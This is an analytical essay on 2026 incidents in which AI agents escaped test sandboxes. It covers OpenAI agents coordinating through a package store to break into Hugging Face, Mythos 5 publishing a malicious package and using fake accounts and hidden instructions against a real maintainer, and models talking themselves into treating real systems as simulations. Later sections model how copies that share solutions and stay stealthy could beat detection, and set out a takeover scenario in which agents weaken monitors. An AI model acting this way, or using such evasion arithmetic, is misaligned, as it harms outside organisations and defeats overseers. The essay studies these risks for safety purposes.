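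Recombination shows up most clearly in how the agents organised themselves. As the board filled up, an agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea, and it spread. On 13 July an agent accidentally impersonated another, and within about an hour agents were signing their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents had published keys by the end of that day. Mailboxes and digital signatures are old inventions, so the agents only had to recognise when they needed one. But one agent acted on a signed message that it had not checked, and another asked for objections to a risky plan and allowed only about 40 seconds for replies.

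The group could also run experiments that were too risky for a single agent, because a failed experiment might end that agent's run. Organisers sent recruiters to find agents that had little budget left or thought they had been poisoned, and to press them to volunteer. Some of those agents crashed or ended their own runs, and the group learned from the results.

The resets are the best example of agents facing something they did not understand. Their computers sometimes crashed and came back in an earlier state, and nobody had told them why. One agent tried to cause a reset on purpose and was never heard from again. Others blamed a lack of memory, then dropped the idea when computers with plenty of memory also reset. One predicted when the next group of resets would happen and was wrong. Eventually an agent built an automatic log to tell several explanations apart. The agents worked on the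 problem as a person would, including by giving up a theory when the facts contradicted it, but after three days they had probably learned only one fairly minor detail.

The agents did no better with the scorer. Their theory of how it worked was reasonable, because the published test does include the second check, but they had no easy way to test the theory, since an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. Several agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after their runs ended. Most of these attempts failed, and the best one revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. By 13 July the group had no general way past the scorer and was unaware that it didn't need one.

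So the agents did well at problems that resembled their training, even when the details were new, and badly at the two problems that required a theory of something unfamiliar. If they had been trying to evade people hunting them, mistakes like these could have gotten them caught. But the mistakes did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents broke into its servers while pursuing a wrong theory.

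Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions by the attacking agents, most of which achieved nothing, according to Fortune (2026). The company thought the real change was in how many routes such attackers can try and how quickly they can replace the ones that fail.

### Fresh adaptation or learned habit?

On 8 May, during training, an OpenAI agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents it could not reach, though OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to use Artifactory, the package store, to reach the internet and failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file, reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the store asking for it. By 13 May other agents had found such notes and were adding their own, and by 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet.

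OpenAI had some warning. Around the end of May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store in this way, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests.

On one of two possible readings, the agents then adapted to a new situation. The people who rebuilt the store had blocked some old routes and withdrawn the shared login that earlier agents had used. Within about two days, new agents had built another board by a different method, and they soon found another way onto the internet. No agent remembered the earlier boards, and several were astonished to find that they were not alone. OpenAI says that the board took the models outside the situations in which it usually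 trains them, since they normally cooperate on a shared task through a tool that OpenAI provides.

On the other reading, the agents were repeating a habit. Some of the research model's training took place while agents were using the earlier boards. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages had sometimes earned rewards there, and that the more serious forms became more common as training went on. It thinks this probably made the agents think of a message board more readily in July. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, suspected early on that training was key to understanding the incident. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Hugging Face Incident* treats the attack as a textbook case of an AI that wants to succeed at its tasks, to do the kinds of things that worked before, and to gain whatever makes it more successful in general.

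The two readings explain different parts of what the agents did. Habit better explains why so many of them turned to the package store and welcomed strangers so readily. It can't explain the details, because the routes that had worked in June were closed. Some of the behaviour may also be older than the training run that made the boards common. Willison quotes a timeline in which OpenAI started training an experimental model on 7 May, and the first attempt to break out through Artifactory came the next day. If that attempt was part of the same run, the agent probably had the tendency before the run began.

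A direct test would give the same impossible tasks to two versions of the model, one of them trained without any exposure to message boards. The investigators could not run this test because they had no access to the research model.

Neither reading much supports the idea that weak adaptability keeps AI systems safe. If the agents adapted, they were more adaptable than the argument assumes. If they mostly followed habits, habits were enough to get them out of a sandbox and into another company's servers. The habit reading is more hopeful in one respect, because developers may be able to train a habit away. OpenAI found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems in ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and harness of its public products. The instructions and harness made the agents less inclined to attack those systems, but probably did little to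 reduce their ability to do so.

### How far does this go towards a takeover?

Speaking for herself and not for METR, Cotra wrote that the incident felt like more than half of the way to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. Her comparison included the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how long their plans lasted and how far they would go to deceive. She thought another jump of the same size could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden operation going inside the company that runs them. She expected agents to be capable of setting one up within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

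In her scenario, the hidden agents take over the company first. They weaken the systems meant to find them and bring in more capable models as the company builds them. People keep supplying computers and hand over more of the work. By the time anyone understands what has happened, governments and armed forces may depend on the same AI systems.

She predicted that only the first step could happen in six months. Some readers thought she meant a takeover, and objected that AI would not have the robots or weapons for one by then. The scenario also needs no robots at the start, because people keep doing what the agents need until it is too late. The company would have to miss the operation for a long time, and it is hard to judge how likely that is. OpenAI had signs of trouble from late May and did not understand them until 20 July, but those agents were not hiding from people, and OpenAI is now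 looking for this sort of behaviour.

Others thought it was misleading to call the agents rogue, since they were only trying very hard to complete their tasks. This is probably true of most of them, but it isn't very reassuring, because trying very hard included breaking into Hugging Face. The work on the board also continued after the agents doing it had finished their runs, although one might expect an agent's goal to end with its run, making a lasting operation unlikely. PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a successor. On 19 July, copies of a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access.

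OpenAI agrees that the incident was a "warning shot", but presents it as a rare coincidence of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led agents away from their goals. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved the monitors. Cotra told Axios that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for the gaps.

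Another problem with measuring the distance to a takeover this way is that "more than half" suggests the rest is more of the same. For most of July, nobody opposing the agents understood what they were doing. OpenAI's staff closed the routes they knew about on 5 and 6 July without realising there was a group of agents to keep out, and new agents were back within days. Hugging Face knew it was under attack, and the intrusion ended when it revoked the credentials and closed the flaws. Most of the attackers had already stopped by then, so this was a weak test of whether the full group could have kept its access. An operation like the one Cotra describes would have to survive staff actively looking for it, which the July agents never had to do.

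## How much ingenuity did the other AI break-ins of 2026 take?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face found previously unknown software flaws. Other AI models got into real organisations' systems in 2026 with much less ingenuity. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September, and in August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model it was testing had tried to trick a real software developer.

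Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's study of its own case, groups both with the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents. So the problem is not specific to one developer's training. Anthropic and AISI published long investigations of their cases, so readers can follow what the models did step by step.

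### Anthropic's four incidents

All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, with the secret text hidden on a made-up company's machine. Anthropic wrongly told the models that they had no internet access and did not say which systems they were allowed to touch. Each run used one copy of a model and lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model realised it could no longer finish and tried to abort, but a configuration error had disabled the abort command. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it found a route to the internet and got into an outside organisation's machine, where a password in a file gave it administrator access.

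Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of someone who used a made-up company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions against the right target, it searched for anything else the company might own and found a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded that company's user records, deleted an account and collected people's chat histories. The same mistake happened in three other runs of the exercise.

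An unreleased research model lost its target machine when the test environment shut it down after 24 hours, as Anthropic's partner had configured it to do. The model searched for the machine, concluded that the internet it had reached was a replica, and scanned about 9,000 addresses. It broke into a real company's application through an exposed debugging page and a well-known kind of database attack. Much later it came across the company's name, declared the target out of scope and stopped.

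Claude Mythos 5 met the most obstacles. In a setup guide for the made-up company's developers, it found an instruction to install a Python package, and it noticed that the package did not exist on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. If the model published a package with that name, the company's computers would fetch and run it. Publishing required a PyPI account, which required an email address, and the email services it tried required a phone number. The model searched for free phone numbers, tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. The model took about 1,300 actions to get from deciding to publish the package to the first upload.

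Fifteen outside computers installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware. One firm's scanner leaked login details, which the model used to get into the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the model was preparing another when its session timed out.

### AISI's test of Mythos 5

AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. GPT-5.6 Sol reused login tokens that another agent had left on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said that a separate attempt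 to set up a server with malicious files did not work.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target uses. It proposed a malicious change to a public project on GitHub and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them. When someone publicly questioned the change, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change. The model's use of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, set off an alert at AISI, which stopped every run within about an hour.

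AISI's instructions were partly to blame, because in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the exercise had no solution within its limits. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed and behaved the same way.

| Model | Task | What stood in the way | What the model did | Technique | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, early version | Capture the flag | It had cut off its own target and could not abort | Took over an outsider's machine | Using a password left in a file | Its token budget ran out |
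| Opus 4.7 | Name a user of a chat application | It could not get the name from the right target | Attacked a real company with a similar name | Basic | The company's server stopped responding |
| Research model | Capture the flag | The target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into a real company's application | Basic | The model recognised the company as real |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | Capture the flag | Sign-up checks | Published a malicious package | Familiar, with many attempts at each step | The session timed out |
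| Mythos 5, AISI's test | Break into a simulated network | A hard task, sometimes with faulty instructions, then a maintainer | Proposed malicious code and used fake accounts | Familiar tactics in a new combination | The maintainer refused, and AISI shut the test down |

### How inventive were they?

The first three cases took almost no ingenuity. Anthropic's first disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not use any complex flaws. At least two of the organisations did not notice the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

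Of these cases, the PyPI incident comes closest to an agent trying to rent a server. The model had to get past several obstacles in a row, each a variant of a known problem, and it did so by trying the usual options until one worked. The plan was not new either, since attackers have planted malicious packages on public sites for years.

AISI's case has the best claim to originality, but even its methods were old. In 2024 a programmer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Whoever put it there had spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust, while other accounts, probably fake, complained about how slowly the project was moving. Mythos 5's training data may well have included accounts of that attack. The model tried a hurried version of it over a few days and added the hidden instructions for AI assistants, which a human attacker could also have done.

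Ordinary checks still stopped Mythos 5 fairly often. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises that invited similar attacks. When the model did not complete one, it mostly cited practical barriers in its reasoning, such as a blocked email port or a test to keep bots from opening accounts. Several newer Claude models instead mostly said the attack was out of scope or harmful.

### Did the models notice where they were?

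Anthropic's models were mistaken from the start about where they were. A person in their place would probably have become suspicious when opening an email account required a phone number. Noticing such things seems to be a basic part of adapting, since nobody can work out how to act in a new situation while still treating it as the old one. If so, the models did harm because they adapted poorly, which counts against the argument that poor adaptability keeps AI systems safe.

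Mythos 5's mistake about the date fits this reading well. Early in its run it noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was outside what it had seen in training. When the security firms' scanners installed its package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise. Anthropic suggests that training may have encouraged this, because many training tasks take place on mock websites, where it is correct to conclude that nothing is real.

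But the model could recognize the evidence that it was acting on real systems. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the preceding context, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. In the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly treated the results as signs of the real internet in about 1% of cases. Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. A few hundred actions later, the figure was usually below 25%, although more evidence had accumulated.

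So the weakness was in revising a plan already under way. Accident investigators see something similar in pilots who continue a landing in worsening weather. Järviniemi and colleagues call the model's behavior "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files in their projects. The researchers counted 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model were merely bad at judging evidence, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion.

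A failure to notice explains Opus 4.7's behaviour even less well. In its reasoning, the model called the website and its users real, but it continued because it assumed the exercise's organisers had arranged for the company to take part. When Anthropic asked who exactly had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

The distinction affects what to expect from better models. If the models could not recognise a changed situation, they would also struggle to escape, because an agent that mistakes security firms for actors would soon be stopped. If they could recognise it but kept finding reasons to continue, greater intelligence alone may not help, and the remedy is training. Some evidence supports the second view. Anthropic continued training a half-trained version of Mythos 5 with more tasks meant to teach it appropriate limits, including impossible ones that rewarded it only for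 accepting failure. In simulated tests, its biased reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had dropped early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now calls dropping them a mistake.

### Telling the model the truth

AISI restarted Mythos 5 from just before it proposed its malicious change. On long tasks, the harness summarizes earlier work, and the model continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues added to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the responses so that nobody could be harmed.

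Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they stopped to ask it directly, it took only about four additions for it to say, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, though for some the gap depended on how the researchers worded the question. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" worked much better, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

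Anthropic's own replays seem at first to conflict with this. Mythos 5 never uploaded its package when a line in the latest output explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, although in 22% of runs it searched for a simulated site instead. Weaker hints, such as genuine security certificates, changed what the model said but not what it did. In one replay, it reasoned that the site looked real or was a very complete simulation, and said it was "proceeding regardless".

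The position of the information probably explains some of the difference. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time after three more turns of work. AISI's corrections were in a summary of past work, where a long account of the plan could outweigh them.

These replays were simulations, so a model that decided nothing was real was right. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it was too aware that the replays were simulated. Mythos 5 could have been responding to small signs of artificiality in some runs, but that doesn't explain why it told the researchers that it would harm a real person and then attacked anyway.

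Letting a model stop may be the easiest precaution. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with instructions that allowed it to end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had asked eight times to be allowed to stop.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

Some observers thought the disclosures were partly marketing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who paraphrased Anthropic's message as a boast that it had beaten OpenAI by three companies to one. Another of its analysts noted that neither company's hacks would have happened without prompting. But a company trying to look impressive would probably not choose break-ins that used weak passwords, and Anthropic's later account was less flattering than its first. In July it called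 the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, and was encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself. In September it called the behaviour misaligned. When it replayed the moment at which that model had stopped, the model backed off in only 5.5% of runs. By then AISI, a government body with no products to sell, had reported similar behaviour.

The objection to the word "rogue", which people also raised about the Hugging Face agents, is stronger. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no attempt to hide anything from its staff and no coordination between copies. One model repeatedly asked to stop. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, calls this "genie behavior" instead, presumably after the genie that grants a wish in a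 way its owner never wanted. That seems a better description. People had not lost control by the usual definition either, since AISI could stop its agents within an hour of looking into the alert.

The choice of word makes little difference to the maintainer, though. AISI never told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, but the model invented several people to deceive him.

All these tests ran without the safeguards that come with released products, and Anthropic found that its filters against hacking would have blocked its three main incidents. That is reassuring about ordinary customers, but less so about research departments and testing organisations, which switch such filters off to see what a model can do. Another Anthropic monitor, which checks records afterwards for sabotage and recklessness, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written claims that everything was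 simulated misled the monitor too. When Anthropic showed it the actions and their results without the model's reasoning, it flagged about half.

Finally, the defences were weak. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, sees these incidents as failures of containment and argues that the cybersecurity basics of the past three decades still decide the outcome. The evidence mostly supports him. PyPI's own security systems removed the malicious package, and the maintainer rejected the malicious code. None of the five cases shows what these models could do against a well-defended company. But many companies are poorly defended, and one of the victims here was a security firm. AISI also warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody being alert.

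The maintainer was the closest thing to an adaptive opponent in any of these tests, but he was not looking for attackers. He carefully reviewed one proposed change and rejected it. Mythos 5 then covered its tracks and considered a new identity, as a human fraudster might, but AISI ended the run, so it is unknown whether a second attempt would have gone better.

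## Can numbers and persistence make up for weak improvisation when people fight back?

Ordinary checks stopped Mythos 5 fairly often, but an escaped AI could make many copies of itself and let each one keep trying. Simple arithmetic shows how much this could help an AI that improvises badly, and where the estimate could easily be wrong.

### A thousand copies or thirty tries

Suppose an agent must get past three unfamiliar obstacles, has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each, and must stop after any failure. It succeeds in $0.1^3$, or one in 1,000, of its runs.

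If 1,000 copies each make one run and their luck is independent, the chance that they all fail is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 63%. With $N$ copies, $n$ obstacles and a chance $p$ of passing each, the formula is

$$1-(1-p^n)^N$$

This is a wasteful way to search because the 900 or so copies that fail at the first obstacle get no benefit from the 100 or so that pass it. If a copy that gets past an obstacle tells the others how, each obstacle takes ten tries on average, so the group needs about 30 tries for all three. Without sharing, the copies would need about 1,110 tries, counting each attempt at an obstacle as one try. With ten obstacles, the totals rise to about 100 tries with sharing and 11 billion without it.

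OpenAI's agents shared work like this on their message board in July 2026. But sharing helps only if one copy's solution also works for the others and the group can try again after a failure. A sign-up form on a large website usually meets both conditions, but an agent trying to talk an administrator out of closing an account may get only one chance.

### Do copies fail in the same places?

An agent that succeeds "one time in ten" might have a 10% chance on each attempt at any obstacle. Or it might always get past a tenth of the obstacles it could meet and never the rest. In that case, all 1,000 copies get stuck in the same place, so the chance of success stays at one in 1,000, and no copy has a solution to share with the others.

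Real models are somewhere in between. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied small language models trying 128 mathematics problems many times, and repeated attempts to get leading models to answer harmful requests. If each try at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$, so the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially. Across a whole set of problems, progress was usually much slower, because a small share had a tiny chance of success and stayed unsolved long after the rest.

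The number of tries needed can depend heavily on how much the chance of success varies between problems. If every problem has a 50% chance of being solved on each try, seven tries leave less than 1% of them unsolved. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is still 50%, but the share unsolved after $k$ tries is $1/(k+1)$, so it takes 99 tries to get down to 1%.

Recent tests of agents show the same effect. For *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) hid security flaws in 250 pieces of real software and asked eleven models to find and repair the flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67% of its attempts. If that had been its chance on every task, at least one of four attempts would have succeeded on nearly 99% of tasks, but the actual figure was 79%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 64% of its attempts, and at least one of four attempts succeeded on 73%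 of tasks. It succeeded in all four attempts on 138 tasks, none on 68 and some on 44. Some of the repeated failures may have been refusals, because attempts blocked by a developer's safety filter also counted as failures.

Other tests found more variation. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that on 57% of 79 tasks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A second model did so on 49%. Extra copies help much more when results vary like this.

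Different models can also make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among people, it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging any number of forecasts is no better than averaging 1.3 independent ones, compared with five at 0.2. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more on wrong answers when they come from the same company or are more accurate.

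These studies tested older models on answering questions, whereas an escape attempt may need only one copy to succeed. On CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together repaired 226 of the 250 programs, while the best of them alone repaired 198. So a mixed group would probably fail on fewer problems than the same number of copies of one model. A runaway agent could try to assemble such a group, since agents in replication experiments have already installed other developers' models.

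### What does a longer run buy?

An agent can also retry within a single run and learn from its failures. If it has a one in ten chance of passing a step, forty independent tries give it about a 98.5% chance of passing at least once, as long as no failure ends the run.

Something like this probably helps explain how models now finish long tasks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. If the steps were all equally hard, that implies a success rate of about 98.4% per step. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts, which implies about 96% per step. In AISI's earlier tests of models released up to February 2026, the best run got through 22 steps. The simulated company had no active defenders, though AISI plans to add them.

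Larger token budgets raise success rates, but with diminishing returns. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success on hacking tasks rose by about the same amount each time the testers doubled a model's token budget. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate, the next five points would take roughly another 50 million tokens, and the five after that another 100 million. This is still cheap, since a run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average.

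Starting from scratch each time is less efficient. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) analyses agents that return to the original instructions after each failure and keep no notes. Easy tasks tend to succeed first, so the remaining ones are harder and each further success takes more tries. If half of 100 tasks have a 50% chance of success per try and the other half have a 1% chance, the agent needs about four tries per success in the first round and about 90 in the tenth, when almost all the remaining tasks are hard.

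The benefit of extra computing also depends on the task. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI compared computing budgets on seven benchmarks in 2026. It found that extra computing helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running a program, and very little when feedback is late or missing. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the standard budget.

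Persistence should help an agent a great deal with copying and installing software, but much less with judging whether someone is watching, which is a problem if the agent is trying to stay hidden. An agent that installs a program wrongly usually gets an error message within seconds, but a security team that has noticed the agent has every reason not to let it know.

### What changes when someone might notice?

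Each failed try may alert the defenders. If the chance of that is 1% per try, 30 failed tries all go unnoticed about 74% of the time ($0.99^{30}$), and 1,000 all go unnoticed about once in 23,000 times.

The table gives the chance that one copy gets past all three obstacles before anybody notices, assuming that the copies keep starting again until the first alert, which ends the whole effort. For copies that work separately, a whole run counts as one try.

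| Chance of detection per try | Copies work separately | Copies share solved steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 50% | 97% |
| 1% | 9% | 75% |
| 5% | 2% | 28% |
| 10% | 1% | 11% |

Running more copies doesn't change these odds, because it speeds up both success and detection. Using 10,000 copies instead of ten only brings the result sooner. Sharing and stealth matter far more. With a 1% risk of detection, sharing between copies raises the chance of success from 9% to 75%. Copies that share nothing would have a 50% chance if they could cut the risk of detection to 0.1%.

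Having many copies becomes useful again when defenders are slow. If a company takes ten days to react, 1,000 copies can all make their attempts before it responds. Having many copies also helps if defenders can remove only one at a time.

The model is also too favorable to the agents in other ways. Copies need a channel for sharing solutions, and defenders can find it. Defenders can also change the obstacles so that old solutions stop working. If they replace one solved obstacle for every ten tries the group makes, the group loses solutions about as fast as it finds them and will succeed only with a run of good luck. This fits Ashby's law, under which a stock of responses is enough only while it covers the defenders' moves.

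### Who adapted in the fight over Conficker?

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed four weeks earlier, but many people had not installed the fix. Every day, each infected computer used a fixed rule to generate 250 domain names and checked them for new instructions. The worm's author, who knew the rule, could register one of those names and use it to send instructions, but researchers soon worked out the rule too.

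The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, tells how companies, researchers and the organisations that manage domain names joined forces to block the names before the author could use them. Each new defence met an answer:

| What the defenders did | How the author responded |
| --- | --- |
| Cut off access to a location file that the first version downloaded | Built the file into version B, released on 29 December 2008 |
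| Blocked the 250 names a day | In February 2009, added a way to update the worm without them |
| Kept blocking names | In version C, raised the list to 50,000 names a day under 110 endings such as .com and .cn, and let infected computers pass updates to each other |
| Sought help from more than 100 countries | In April 2009, sent computers with version C an update that installed fake antivirus software and then removed itself |

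The worm could not change its own methods, so its author did all the adapting. Nobody has publicly identified this person, or possibly group. The author wasn't especially original, because researchers already knew the worm's methods of spreading and resisting removal. Its early success came from combining those methods and releasing them quickly. The author also blundered by writing into the worm's code the date, 1 April 2009, on which version C would start using the longer list, and researchers found it there.

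*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a report for ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, concluded that blocking names does not scale. Each time the list of names grew, the defenders had to bring in more organisations, and some would not act without a court order. Defenders can also run out of money. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye registered the names that another criminal network, Srizbi, was going to use, which kept Srizbi's operators out for about two weeks. They regained control when FireEye could no longer pay for the registrations.

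In a sense, a fixed program did survive. A year after the first release, versions A and B were still on between five and thirteen million computers, and the number was no longer falling much. Version C, which had cleverer defences, was on far fewer computers and declining. The old versions lasted because so many owners never cleaned their machines, but they were no use to the author, who could not reach them. The working group considered cutting off the author its greatest success, and said its greatest failure was not getting the computers cleaned.

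An AI agent that carried its own model would be harder to neutralise this way. If it were cut off from other copies, it could still act, though it could no longer share solutions with them. But Conficker escaped notice partly by using very little of a computer's capacity, whereas a large model needs expensive chips, whose owners are more likely to notice that someone else is using them.

### How did Emotet come back?

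The criminals behind Emotet used waves of spam to infect computers, then sold access to them. On 27 January 2021, Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) announced that authorities in eight countries had taken control of Emotet's servers. The Record's *Global Operation Takes Down Part of Emotet, 'World's Most Dangerous Malware'* explains that the authorities redirected the infected computers to police-controlled servers. On 25 April, they had the malware removed from all the infected computers.

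Conficker's author had guarded against this sort of takeover by making the worm accept only instructions signed with a secret key. The Emotet case shows that a system for coordinating thousands of machines can also be used to shut them all down. The same could happen to a group of AI agents that relied on one shared store of solutions.

*Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021), written for the SANS Internet Storm Center, describes new Emotet emails that researchers saw on 15 November 2021. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point found that computers infected with Trickbot, another criminal network, had begun installing Emotet. Trickbot had survived a serious attempt to disrupt it in October 2020. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who thought the operators of the Conti ransomware played a large part in Emotet's return.

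Police removed Emotet from every infected machine, so the program could not have come back on its own, despite having had many copies. People rebuilt it with help from other criminals. An AI with public weights could return more easily, because anybody could start it again.

Neither case shows a fixed program beating determined defenders for long. Conficker's old versions survived but didn't do what they were built to do, and Emotet needed people to revive it. But Conficker's author got a long way by using known methods, releasing new versions every few weeks and watching the defenders closely. An AI might produce new versions much faster. A current model would probably have more trouble working out why an old version had stopped working while the defenders were trying to hide the reason.

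### How well do people detect misbehaving agents now?

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its Frontier Risk Report, in which METR judged that AI companies' internal agents could not keep a rogue deployment going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR based this partly on eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems, and on information from the companies. The agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. This fits AISI's finding that larger budgets help least where feedback is poor.

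The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not have access to the researcher's notes, and METR thinks they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had. The most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language on hard tasks, which makes their plans visible to monitors. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors.

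That conclusion applies to models of early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* quotes METR's warning that the risk could rise quickly without stronger alignment, security and monitoring. The conclusion also depends on the company knowing that there is something to look for. In July, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*.

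In practice, the risk of detection per try depends heavily on the monitoring system. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, agents looked for weaknesses in a test copy of the institute's own research platform. A basic commercial alert system flagged nothing they did, while a more advanced one flagged some of their more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain access. Because persistence helped expose the agents, the chance of detection may grow with each retry instead of staying at a fixed 1%. This would make sharing solutions even more valuable to the agents, because a group that shares them needs fewer retries.

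Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in December, argues that developers moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control, which containment depends on, has not kept up with what AI can do. This seems right about OpenAI's slow response in July. It is harder to say whether detection has fallen further behind since then, because developers have improved their monitoring and nobody knows how many incidents remain undiscovered.

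The institute's warning scale has the same problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reserve Level 4 for cases such as widespread incidents, signs of deliberate concealment and measurable harm. But observers can only count what someone has noticed, so the level would not change if a group of agents hid well enough, and a rise might reflect better detection rather than worse behaviour. Testing monitors with staged misbehaviour, as METR did at Anthropic, is more informative because the testers know how much there was to find.

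After defenders detect the agents, they still have to organize a response. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that the industry had no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response to an incident. It warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. In 2009, defenders had to find the right person at each domain registry while Conficker was spreading, and some of their contact details were wrong.

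## Does reinforcement learning on agent tasks make real-world obstacles familiar?

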